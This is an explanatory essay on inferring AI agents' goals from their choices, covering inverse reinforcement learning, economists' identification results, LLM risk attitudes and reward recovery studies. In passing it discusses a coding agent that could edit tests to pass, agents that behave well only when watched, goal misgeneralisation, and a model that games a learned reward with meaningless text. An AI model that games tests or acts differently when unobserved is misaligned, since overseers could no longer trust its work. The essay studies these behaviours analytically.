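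Suppose the agent in the two rooms presses the right button 90 percent of the time, whichever room it is in, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If we set v to zero everywhere, the formula makes pressing the right button worth ln 9, or about 2.20, more than pressing the left one, so the agent likes the button itself and doesn't care which room it ends up in. If we instead make v larger by 2.44 in the right room, the formula gives the same reward for both buttons, and each step in the right room is worth 2.44 more than a step in the left one. The agent then presses the right button because it likes being in the right room. We can't determine which description is correct by watching the agent in these two rooms, however long we watch.

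According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods implicitly set v to a constant, which treats the agent as if it didn't look ahead. In this example, such a method would infer that the agent likes the button.

The observer could instead assume that rewards depend only on the room. The rewards in this example are then unique, up to adding the same constant to both rooms. The observer can also partly test this assumption. If the agent pressed the right button 90 percent of the time in the left room but only 60 percent in the right room, no reward based only on the room would fit, because each button has the same consequences in both rooms.

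### Two environments or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues also prove that two policies can be enough to determine the reward function without such a restriction. The observer needs to see the agent, or two agents with the same reward function, act under different discount factors or in settings where actions have different consequences. The two settings must differ enough that no change of v shifts the rewards in the same way in both, apart from trivial cases where v is constant. Then either no reward function fits both policies, or exactly one does, up to a constant.

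The two-room example meets this condition easily. The table shows how often each agent would press the right button if we changed the setting and the agent knew about the change.

| Setting | Agent that likes the button | Agent that likes the room |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 90% | 77% |
| Either button leads to a random room | 90% | 50% |
| Last press before a known end | 90% | 50% |
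| Bonus of 2 for pressing the left button | 55% | 55% |

The row about the last press illustrates another of their results. If a task has a known end and its rewards stay the same throughout, changes in the agent's behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward function, provided the actions have varied enough effects.

In practice, the settings have to differ a lot. If δ fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent that likes the room would press the right button 89.8 percent of the time instead of 90, and an observer would need tens of thousands of presses to detect the difference. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations for the two settings are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

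For an AI agent, changing the effects of actions is more practical than changing the discount factor, which a developer can't directly set in a trained language model. The result also assumes that the observer knows β and the agent's beliefs in both settings, and that the reward function is the same in both. For example, an agent that keeps pressing the right button after we scramble the buttons may value the button itself, or it may not have noticed the change.

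### What economists fix in advance

Economists reached much the same conclusions about dynamic discrete choice. In their models, an agent repeatedly picks from a few options. Each option's payoff has a systematic part and a random part that the agent sees but the researcher doesn't. Under a common assumption about the random parts, the choice probabilities follow the exponential rule.

John Rust established in 1994 that choices alone don't identify these models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then worked out how much is missing. The researcher has to fix three things in advance:

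- the discount factor
- the probability distribution of the random amounts
- the agent's present and future payoffs from one of the options, which serves as a reference

Once these are fixed, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data, but fixing them at different values gives a different set that fits equally well. Even a model in which agents look ahead predicts the same choices as some model in which they don't, as in the example of the room and the button. Magnac and Thesmar also assume that agents' expectations are correct, so their list doesn't cover the problem of unknown beliefs.

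Economists often set the reference payoffs to zero. This is a substantive assumption, rather than a choice of units, if the true payoffs vary from state to state. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) illustrates the problem with firms that enter and leave a market. A firm pays to enter, pays fixed costs while it operates and recovers some scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on all of these, so they usually set one to zero.

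If researchers set the fixed costs to zero, staying in business looks more profitable than it is. The estimated entry costs and scrap values must then be too high to offset this, or the model would predict too much entry and too little exit. The wrong model fits the firms' recorded behaviour exactly as well as the true one. But when Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a subsidy that covered a percentage of entry costs, the wrong model overstated how many firms would enter and exit. Setting the scrap value to zero instead could make the model predict an effect in the wrong direction.

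### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data.

| Change to the agent's situation | Same prediction from all fitting payoffs? |
|---|---|
| Add an amount known in advance to some payoffs | yes |
| Remove one of the options | yes, if the remaining states and their transitions stay the same |
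| Change some payoffs by a percentage | only under restrictive conditions |
| Give one group of agents another group's payoffs | only in special cases |
| Change what the actions lead to | generally not |

The two rooms follow this pattern. Both agents respond the same way to a bonus of 2 for the left button, but they respond differently when the buttons are scrambled. The effect of a percentage change is hard to predict because the observer doesn't know the amount it applies to. For example, Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance estimated when a manager would replace an engine. Without Rust's extra assumptions about costs, we can't predict the effect of making replacement 10 percent more expensive.

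The distinction also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of how American farmers decide whether to plant crops. The original model assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero, but the researchers were able to reject that assumption using data on land prices. The original and revised models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. However, they predicted effects in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

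An observer of an AI agent can use these results to choose which questions to ask. If the developer removes one of the agent's tools and nothing else about the task changes, the observer can predict, without knowing the reward function, how the agent will divide its choices among the remaining tools. Adding a known amount to the agent's reward is difficult. A firm's profits and a subsidy are both in dollars, but we don't know how much an agent values a point that we promise it in a prompt. Prediction is hardest when the agent moves to a setting where its actions have different consequences, as happens when a developer releases an agent after testing it.

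Correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make many predictions possible again, including some about changed consequences. In the game show, assuming power utility leaves only γ unknown, so the observer can predict choices over prizes that no contestant has faced.

### When the ambiguity reverses an agent's behaviour

For Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the observer's question. Someone who wants to copy an optimal agent in the same environment can use any reward function that has exactly the same optimal actions as the true one. (The constant reward doesn't qualify, because it makes every action optimal.)

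A new environment can remove this safety. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. They prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any number we pick, some reward function fits everything observed in the old environment and gives the action that expected reward in the new one. This holds even if the observer knows the exact long-run value of each action in the old environment, which is more than anyone could learn from a record of choices.

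Suppose a coding agent's submissions pass the hidden tests 80 percent of the time. Submitting has an expected reward of 0.8 if a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, but also if a pass is worth −1 and a failure 8. An agent that wants to fail therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to pass, as long as the pass rate stays at 80 percent. If better tools raise the pass rate to 99 percent, submitting is worth 0.99 to the agent that wants to pass and −0.91 to the agent that wants to fail. If both could leave the task for a reward of 0, only the agent that wants to pass would submit.

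The theorem describes which reward functions an observer can't rule out, but a little variation in the record can rule out many of them. The coding agent in the earlier sections spent five minutes on a check that raised its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90. An agent that wanted to fail, and knew what the check would achieve, would have had no reason to run it. The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears, although potential shaping and the free choice of v remain.

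### Goals at different levels of detail

The methods so far assume that there is a true reward function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an agent's goals are objective. One of their arguments is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only later. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the recorded behaviour may fit the description with or without it.

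Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. They accept that these measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

Part of this objection is the identification problem again. If two descriptions of the mouse's goal predict different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can test that situation, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food. If they always predict the same behaviour, an observer who only wants predictions doesn't have to choose between them. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, though, that the observer has to decide which distinctions to consider, and experimenters won't test a condition that nobody has thought of.

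An observer concerned about safety may not need to know the agent's exact goal, because all the goals that fit its choices may rule out a dangerous action. Similarly, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, the economists Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate bounds on an outcome, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, without first settling on one payoff function. The bounds cover the outcome under every model consistent with the data and the assumptions.

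For example, suppose a coding agent could edit the tests and be certain to pass, but instead submits an honest fix with an 80 percent chance of passing. If passing is worth 1, and the agent knew about the shortcut and its chances, then its goal must put a net penalty of at least 0.20 on editing the tests. It may dislike cheating, want to please the user or prefer to leave other people's files alone. The observer can rule out every goal with a net penalty below 0.20 without knowing which of these reasons applies. If the penalty is the same in another task, the agent won't edit the tests there to raise its chance of passing by less than 0.20, but it might do so to raise it by 0.50.

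However, the agent may also have declined because it expected someone to catch it. The feasible set also includes the goal of not getting caught, under which the net penalty disappears when nobody is watching. The observer can rule out this goal only with a choice that the agent believes nobody will see.

An agent's choices also reveal little about the rewards in places it never went. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's path restricts the rewards in unvisited states only by ruling out values high enough to have made a visit worthwhile. If an agent could have reached a payment system during testing but never did, we can put an upper limit on what it expected to gain there. If it had no way in, its choices put no limit on how much it would value access.

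## Combining choices from different environments

A *Deal or No Deal* contestant plays once, but a developer can run an AI agent thousands of times on many different tasks and start each run with no memory of the others. The observer can then combine choices from several environments, which are tasks with their own states, actions, consequences and rewards.

### What rerunning an agent makes possible

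On television, accepting an offer ends the game, so if Susanne had taken €75,300 in round eight, nobody would have learned how she would respond to €125,000 in round nine. A developer can start a model in either round, and so can get upper and lower bounds on γ from any decision in the game.

Reruns also allow a cleaner test of whether luck changes risk aversion. In the last round of the television data, the acceptance rates of neutral contestants and losers differed by 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about 19. With 1,000 runs for each history, the standard error would be about 2 points. The developer could also end a lucky game and an unlucky one with an identical final choice, so that only the history differs. The result would apply only to that model, however many runs there were.

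If a model refuses an offer in 60 percent of 1,000 identical runs, the observer knows its probability of refusing to within about 3 percentage points. But repeating one decision can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same choice, so the observer has to change the environment to tell them apart.

### An agent that counts what it has already earned

Contestants receive nothing until the game ends, but many tasks pay out along the way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the expected-utility model to such tasks. Their agent chooses the policy that maximises the average value of

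U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

Here r₁ to r_H are the task's rewards at each of the H steps, and U is an increasing utility function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the rewards and wants to infer U.

Because U applies to the total, the agent's best action can depend on what it has already earned. Suppose an agent with power utility and γ = 0.5 can choose between €50 and a gamble with equal chances of €150 and nothing. If it has earned nothing, the gamble is worth €37.50 to it, so it takes the €50. If it has earned €1,000, the gamble is worth about €74, so it takes the gamble.

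Most IRL methods assume that an agent's action depends only on its current state. If the record leaves out earnings, and the agent reaches this choice with €1,000 in half the runs, the observer will see it gamble half the time. Under the exponential choice rule, the observer would infer that the agent is indifferent between the two options, although it has a clear preference in every run. Adding past earnings to the state solves this, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli limit this number by rounding the rewards.

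They also asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward, for each state, step and amount earned so far. Ten members' choices depended on past earnings. This is weak evidence for the model, since the group was small and asking about each amount separately may have suggested that the amount should matter. Choices would also depend on past earnings if people had a reference point that adjusts slowly as their luck changes, which Post and colleagues proposed for game-show contestants. The other five members were not necessarily risk-neutral, because some risk-averse utility functions, such as the exponential one, give the same choices at every level of earnings.

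### Utilities that agree in one environment and disagree in another

Even if the model is right, choices in one environment may fit utility functions that disagree in the next. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, rescaled to euros, has two gambles:

- Gamble A pays €0, €25, €75 or €100 with equal probability.
- Gamble B pays €25 or €75 with equal probability.

The agent chooses A. If U(0) = 0, this choice is optimal whenever U(100) is at least U(25) + U(75). Both of these functions satisfy the condition:

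| | U(0) | U(25) | U(75) | U(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Second utility function | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

In a new environment, gamble B pays €100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Its expected utility is 0.597 under both functions, while gamble A's is 0.505 under the first and 0.7475 under the second. An agent with the first function would therefore switch to B, and an agent with the second would stay with A.

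The first function is odd because it makes €75 hardly better than nothing. Assuming power utility removes most of the ambiguity. Choosing A in the first environment then implies a γ of 0 or less, and only an agent with γ below about −4.6 would switch to B in the second. Such an agent would prefer an even chance of €100 or nothing to a certain €88.

Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for changes in the rewards. They also show that copying an agent can go wrong in the original environment, because different utility functions can fit the agent's choices, and a policy that is almost optimal under one of them can be much worse under another.

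However, if the observer knows the agent's optimal policies in every possible environment, only one utility function fits. In one simple set of environments, the agent chooses between €50 for certain and a probability p of winning €100, with a different p in each environment. If the agent switches to the gamble at p = 0.7, then U(50) is 0.7 times U(100). The observer can locate the switching point to within 0.001 using ten such choices, each halving the range for p. The observer can do the same for other amounts and, if U is reasonably smooth, fill in the gaps between them.

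Cao and colleagues needed only two suitable environments because their agent's error rates reveal how strongly it prefers some choices to others, whereas the agent in Lazzati and Metelli's theorem never makes mistakes.

When data are limited, Lazzati and Metelli calculate how much expected utility the agent's choices would have lost in each environment if a candidate function were the true one. They add up these losses and keep the candidate if the total is below a chosen threshold. This tolerates small mistakes, but the total can be low even when the candidate explains one environment badly, so it helps to check each loss separately too.

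### Choosing environments that separate the candidates

An environment is informative if the remaining candidates predict different choices in it. For example, a task without chance can't show how risk-averse an agent is, because every agent that prefers more reward to less will choose the highest total.

The coding agent from earlier sections ran one five-minute check, skipped a second and later ran a twenty-minute check. There were three explanations for this: a low cost per minute combined with a mistaken belief that second checks achieve little, a fixed cost per check, or a habit of checking once. Now suppose a new task offers five checks of one minute each, and each raises the chance of success by 0.02. The prompt states these gains, because otherwise we wouldn't know what the agent expected in the new environment. If it believes the prompt, the explanations predict:

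| Explanation | Checks run in the new task |
|---|---|
| Cost of 0.001 to 0.005 per minute | 5 |
| Cost of 0.03 to 0.10 per check | 0 |
| Habit of checking once | 1 |

One new environment is enough here because the original checks differed mainly in length, and the new task varies the number and length of checks separately. Lazzati and Metelli mention work by Cheng and colleagues (2023), who use a different model of risk and choose new environments to reduce the remaining ambiguity.

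Training environments may also fail to separate two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting it and reaching the end required the same moves and earned the same score. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend.

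An observer with only the training record would have had to keep both goals in the feasible set. Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart. When Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often.

A new environment may also show that neither candidate goal is right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. If an observer had assumed a single constant goal, neither the cheese nor the corner would have explained all of the agent's choices.

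In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used informative environments to prevent the problem. They concentrated training on environments where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score, which tend to be those where an unintended goal leads to different actions from the intended one. In simple grid worlds, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though it didn't always work.

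### Stopping problems in which the observer can't see the evidence

The game-show inversion requires the observer to know what the contestant knew at each offer. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) drops this requirement. The agent in this paper tries to determine an unknown state x, such as whether a program has a bug. It gathers noisy evidence one piece at a time, with a cost for each piece, and updates its beliefs correctly each time. Eventually it stops and takes a final action a, with stopping cost s(x, a).

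The observer sees the true state and the final action in many trials, but doesn't see the evidence or know how reliable it was. The trials come from at least two environments with different stopping costs. The agent's initial beliefs, the reliability of the evidence and the cost of gathering it are the same in all of them. The method estimates separate stopping costs for each environment, so unlike Lazzati and Metelli's method, it doesn't require the whole goal to stay constant.

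A single environment isn't enough, because some cost of gathering evidence will explain whatever amount the agent gathers there. With two or more environments, the observer can check two conditions, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy take from the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean.

The first is No Improving Action Switches (NIAS). For every final action a that the agent takes in environment m, and every alternative b,

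Σₓ p_m(x | a) · [s_m(x, a) − s_m(x, b)] ≤ 0

Here p_m(x | a) is the share of trials ending in action a in which the true state was x. The condition means the agent couldn't have lowered its average cost by taking b instead in all the trials where it took a.

The second is No Improving Action Cycles (NIAC), which compares environments. Let C_n be the average cost of gathering evidence in environment n. Let G(n, s_m) be the average stopping cost if the agent gathered evidence as it does in environment n but faced the stopping costs of environment m. For every pair of environments,

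G(m, s_m) + C_m ≤ G(n, s_m) + C_n

In other words, the agent couldn't have done better in one environment by gathering evidence the way it does in another. An observer who doesn't know the C values can cancel them by adding these inequalities around a cycle of environments, for example from 1 to 2 and back to 1. The remaining condition is that exchanging the approaches around the cycle wouldn't reduce the total stopping cost.

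A computer can check quickly whether any stopping costs satisfy both conditions. If none do, the agent's choices don't fit the model. Otherwise, the method returns the whole set of costs that fit. The observer never has to solve the agent's stopping problem, so the method doesn't need backward induction.

### An example with two environments

Suppose an agent reviews programs, half of which have a bug. For each program, it runs tests one at a time and then approves or rejects the program. The programs are demos in the first environment and handle payments in the second.

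| Environment | Buggy programs approved | Sound programs rejected | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| Payments | 4% | 10% | 9 |

We scale penalties so that running one test has a penalty of 1. Let M be the penalty for approving a buggy program and F the penalty for rejecting a sound one, with a subscript for the environment.

NIAS limits the ratio of M to F. Out of 100 demos, the agent approves 10 buggy programs and 45 sound ones. If approving them was at least as good as rejecting them, 10M₁ is at most 45F₁. The agent rejects the other 40 buggy programs and 5 sound ones. If rejecting those was at least as good as approving them, 5F₁ is at most 40M₁. Approving a buggy demo is therefore between 0.125 and 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. For payments, the same calculation gives a ratio between about 0.10 and 22.5.

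NIAC limits M itself. If the agent had tested the demos as thoroughly as the payment programs, then for every 100 demos it would have run 400 more tests and approved 8 fewer buggy programs. It chose not to, so 8M₁ is at most 400, which means M₁ is at most 50. It did run the extra tests on the payment programs, so M₂ is at least 50. F doesn't affect these limits because the agent rejects the same share of sound programs in both environments.

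This calculation assumes that if the agent used one environment's approach in the other, it would still approve and reject programs on the same evidence. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy ensure this by assuming that the penalties for the two kinds of mistake don't differ too much. In the example, M₂ can be at most 4.5 times F₂. If M₂ were larger, an agent with only as much evidence as it gathers for demos would do better to reject every payment program.

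More environments narrow the set. Suppose the agent also reviews internal tools, where it approves 10 percent of buggy programs, rejects 10 percent of sound ones and runs 7 tests on average. The bounds are then:

| Environment | Cost of approving a buggy program, two environments | With internal tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Demos | at most 50 tests | at most 40 |
| Internal tools | – | 40 to 67 |
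| Payments | at least 50 | at least 67 |

Without the average number of tests, the first two environments would show only that M₂ is at least as large as M₁. Setting all the costs to zero would also fit, as it would for any record. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends excluding this trivial solution by requiring the inequalities to hold by a positive margin.

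The conditions can also show that no costs fit the agent's choices. If the agent had approved 25 percent of the buggy payment programs after 9 tests each, its approach to demos would have taken fewer tests and been more accurate. No positive M₂ could then explain why it didn't use that approach on the payment programs.

That conclusion relies on the tests being equally informative in both environments. Suppose bugs in payment programs are harder to find, and the agent would have missed 40 percent of them with the approach it uses for demos. Then the extra tests prevented 18 buggy approvals per 100 programs, and the lower bound on M₂ falls from 50 to about 22. A developer using this method should check that the agent is about equally good at both tasks, for instance by letting it run a fixed number of tests in each.

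An agent can meet the conditions without being optimal in the usual sense, because the observer compares its approach in each environment only with its approaches in the others. For example, an agent that wasted half of its tests in every environment could still meet them.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested the method on simulated agents that decide between hypotheses. With three environments and 100,000 trials in each, the inferred set contained the true costs. In a larger simulation with 100 environments and 10 million trials in each, they chose a single estimate from the set, which had an error of about 4 percent at best. They got this figure by adjusting a setting of the method and comparing each result with the true costs, which a real observer wouldn't know.

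### Do language models have a constant attitude to risk?

Lazzati and Metelli's method can combine choices from different environments only if the same utility function applies in all of them. We can test whether this holds for a language model by measuring its attitude to risk under different conditions.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with five models in a betting game. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Players saw ten red and blue boxes, in splits from 6:4 to 9:1, and bet on the colour of the one box that hid a coin. People bet much more as the odds improved, while the models' bets changed less. In a fitted model of choice, GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, and the other three were less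 risk-averse.

A single risk aversion parameter γ can mislead when a player hardly responds to the odds. Suppose a player with power utility always stakes 60 percent of its money on the likelier colour, a winning bet pays as much as the stake, and the player has no other money. That stake is optimal for γ = 0.29 when the boxes are split 6:4, but for γ = 1.58 when they are split 9:1. Both values are sensible on their own, so an observer has to combine the two bets to see that no constant γ fits.

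In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for consistency across much more varied tasks. They compared 100 people with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. (Newer models have superseded these too.) The tasks were steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing a portfolio among investments. Each model did each task 100 times.

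In every trial, the agent rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted its decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated how the decisions changed with perceived danger. They measured an agent's attitude to risk as its expected category, averaged over all levels of perceived danger. This distinguishes an agent that thinks a situation is safe from one that sees the danger and accepts it.

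Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement after leaving out Grok 4, a choice that depends on having seen the results. Even so, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rankings were random, the probability of finding a model whose removal produces perfect agreement would be below 1 in 2,000.

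Grok 4 was also less consistent within a task. In the patient task, 66 percent of its decisions at similar levels of perceived danger fell into the most common category, compared with at least 91 percent for every other model. The measure of caution in the drone task may also have contributed to Grok 4's change of rank. An agent counts as aggressive in that task if it moves forward when it should be correcting for the wind, so a model that navigates badly could look aggressive.

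The inversion needs each model's γ to stay the same across tasks, and a stable ranking of models doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two models have γ values of 1 and 2 in one task, and 3 and 4 in another. Their order is the same, but no single γ fits the first model's choices from both tasks. Sun and colleagues note that the absolute thresholds varied between tasks. Their results support predicting that one model will be more cautious than another, but don't justify applying a numerical bound from investments to patient care.

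The measure also relies on the models' own ratings of danger, which may differ from the beliefs they act on. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the trial, so the outcome could have influenced the rating. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test.

### Stated plans and actual choices

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say about their attitude to risk with the risks they take. It tested four small models with public weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The first two date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer models to replace them.

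The researchers added a fixed vector to a model's internal activity and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two risk-taking tasks. Vectors derived from descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of vector type, model and questionnaire, but had no clear effect on behaviour in any of the 40 combinations of vector type, model and task. Vectors derived from the difference between a model's own bolder and more cautious choices clearly changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had little effect on the questionnaires. At least for these models, asking about risk tolerance is a poor substitute for observing choices.

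The vectors from a model's own choices also transferred poorly, keeping only 7 percent of their effect when used on the other task. If one internal attitude to risk controlled the model's choices in both tasks, we would expect a vector that changes it to work in both. The method may have failed to find such a vector, but the result is still a reason for caution about combining choices across tasks. It is compatible with the stable ranking that Sun and colleagues found, because one model could be more cautious than another in every task, but for a different reason in each.

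The two tasks resemble stopping problems. In one, a player turns over cards to earn points until they choose to stop or hit a loss card. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon may burst. In the usual versions, people make one decision at a time. Kocielnik and colleagues instead asked the models how many cards they would turn over or how many times they would pump, and recorded the probability of each answer, so they didn't observe any sequence of decisions.

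For an ideal planner, the two versions of the card task are equivalent. Suppose 31 of 32 cards earn 10 points each, and the other is a loss card that wipes out the winnings and costs another 100 points. A risk-neutral player should plan to turn 11 cards. If it turns them one at a time, it should also stop after the eleventh, because by then it has learned only that it hasn't hit the loss card yet.

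A language model may plan to turn 11 cards but stop after 5 or carry on to 20. A developer could run both versions of the task and infer γ from each. If the two values differ, the model's goal may have changed between versions, or its planning may have failed in one of them. Stating the odds before every card would help distinguish these explanations, because it makes each decision easier without changing what the points are worth.

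## Tests on AI systems whose objective is known

Nobody can check whether the bounds on Susanne's γ are right, because its true value is unknown. With an AI system, researchers can choose the objective, hide it from the observer, and see whether the observer can recover it. They may train a model with a known reward, write a goal into its prompt, or train it to keep a secret.

In all these cases, the researchers know only what they rewarded or asked for, and the model may have learned something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A mismatch between the inferred objective and the intended one therefore doesn't always mean the inference failed.

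### Recovering a reward from text before and after training

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. The reward was a toxicity classifier's score with the sign reversed. They then tried to recover this reward from examples of text, using maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

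The method compares two texts at a time, one representing the model's output before the toxicity training and the other its output afterwards. A frozen language model turns each text o into a list of numbers h(o), and the recovered reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(o) = w·h(o) + b

The algorithm adjusts the weights w to put the "after" text ahead of the "before" text by as wide a margin as possible. A pair with margin x adds −x to the total that the algorithm minimises if it is in the right order, and −2x if it is in the wrong order. A margin of 3 adds −3, while a margin of −3 adds 6, so mistakes count double. Larger weights would widen every correct margin without limit, so the formal version of the algorithm caps their size. As in Ng and Russell's method, the researcher supplies the preference for a wide margin.

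Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences with toxicity labels, half of them toxic. The latest version of their paper reports up to 85 percent accuracy in predicting human preferences. The reward recovered with the larger model caught 95 percent of the toxic sentences but also marked 26 percent of the harmless ones as toxic, which works out at 85 percent. (The main text gives 88.5 percent, which doesn't match these error rates.)

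Predicting human preferences is a weaker result than recovering the objective. The language model learned from the classifier's scores, including its mistakes, so an accurate reconstruction would reproduce those mistakes. The recovered reward agreed with the classifier on only 72 percent of the test sentences. On another 14.6 percent, it matched the label and the classifier did not. These disagreements are errors in reconstructing the training reward, even though they would make a toxicity filter more accurate.

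Even perfect agreement on these sentences might not distinguish a reward that penalises swear words from one that penalises hostility, since the two differ only on something like a politely worded threat.

The successful runs also used unusually clean examples, with toxic "before" texts and harmless "after" texts. When the toxicity training had barely changed the smaller model, the recovered reward classified every test sentence as harmless. Although the paper formally treats each piece of a word as an action, the fitted reward compares finished texts, so the observer does not need to compute a continuation value.

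Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared recovered rewards with the true ones more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models in turn. The observer could sample replies from the model before and after training, but couldn't see the reward. They assumed a version of the exponential rule in which training shifts the probabilities that the model started with:

π_after(o) ∝ π_before(o)·exp(β·R(o))

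Suppose training raises the probability of one reply from 1 to 4 percent and lowers that of another from 2 to 1 percent. The first reply's reward then exceeds the second's by (ln 4 − ln ½)/β, or about 2.08/β. An observer who saw only the trained model would compare 4 percent with 1 percent and infer a difference of about 1.39/β.

Beigi and colleagues trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also contained four replies from the original model. They used the network's scores as the recovered reward instead of calculating the ratios above. The rank correlation between the recovered reward and the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. The same reply scored higher under both rewards in 84 to 88 percent of pairs.

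This comparison can reveal only what training changed. If the model flattered users equally often before and after training, the recovered reward will give flattery no weight, even though flattery may be one of the model's goals. The method also requires the earlier version of the model, which a developer has but an outside observer may not.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, calculated a probability distribution over the weights w, because a single recovered reward doesn't show how many others would fit. Their models, again trained against toxicity, had up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the observer saw a short completion from the trained model and one from the original model. Each completion counted as one decision, so this test wasn't sequential either.

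The observer assumes that the trained model's completion probably has the higher reward under the model's objective. If its reward is higher by g, the probability of preferring it is 1/(1 + exp(−β·g)), which is the exponential rule for two options. Suppose β is 1, one candidate reward function scores the trained model's completion higher by 1 in every pair, and another scores both completions the same. The first gives each observed preference a probability of 0.73, and the second gives it 0.50. Ten pairs therefore multiply the odds in favour of the first candidate by about 45. If two candidates have the same gap in every pair, their relative odds never change.

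Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. For Llama-3.2-1B, their measure of its spread (the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix) was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 when they used only one round. Yet accuracy on pairs was about 75 percent with five rounds and 76 percent with one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the same data arrive in one batch or five, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation that made the calculation feasible.

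A narrow distribution can also be wrong, because more data will narrow it even if no weighted sum of the chosen features matches the real objective. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is restrictive for complex behaviour.

To check for spurious explanations, researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how much the plausible reward functions differed in scoring the resulting texts. In random pairs of one text generated with keywords in the prompt and one without, the scores differed more for the keyword text about 87 percent of the time. A toxicity classifier's score separated the two kinds of text only slightly better than chance.

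The check helps spot unfamiliar text, where the inferred reward is unreliable, but it may miss a misleading feature present in all the original pairs. For instance, if the detoxified completions had always been shorter, the distribution could have concentrated on a preference for short text.

Bou and colleagues then used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic language by producing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as with the true reward.

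The fragments illustrate why predicting preferences between existing texts isn't enough. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including text that neither version had written before. The observer's pairs provide little evidence about the reward for such text, just as a record of choices provides little evidence about the reward in places the agent never visited.

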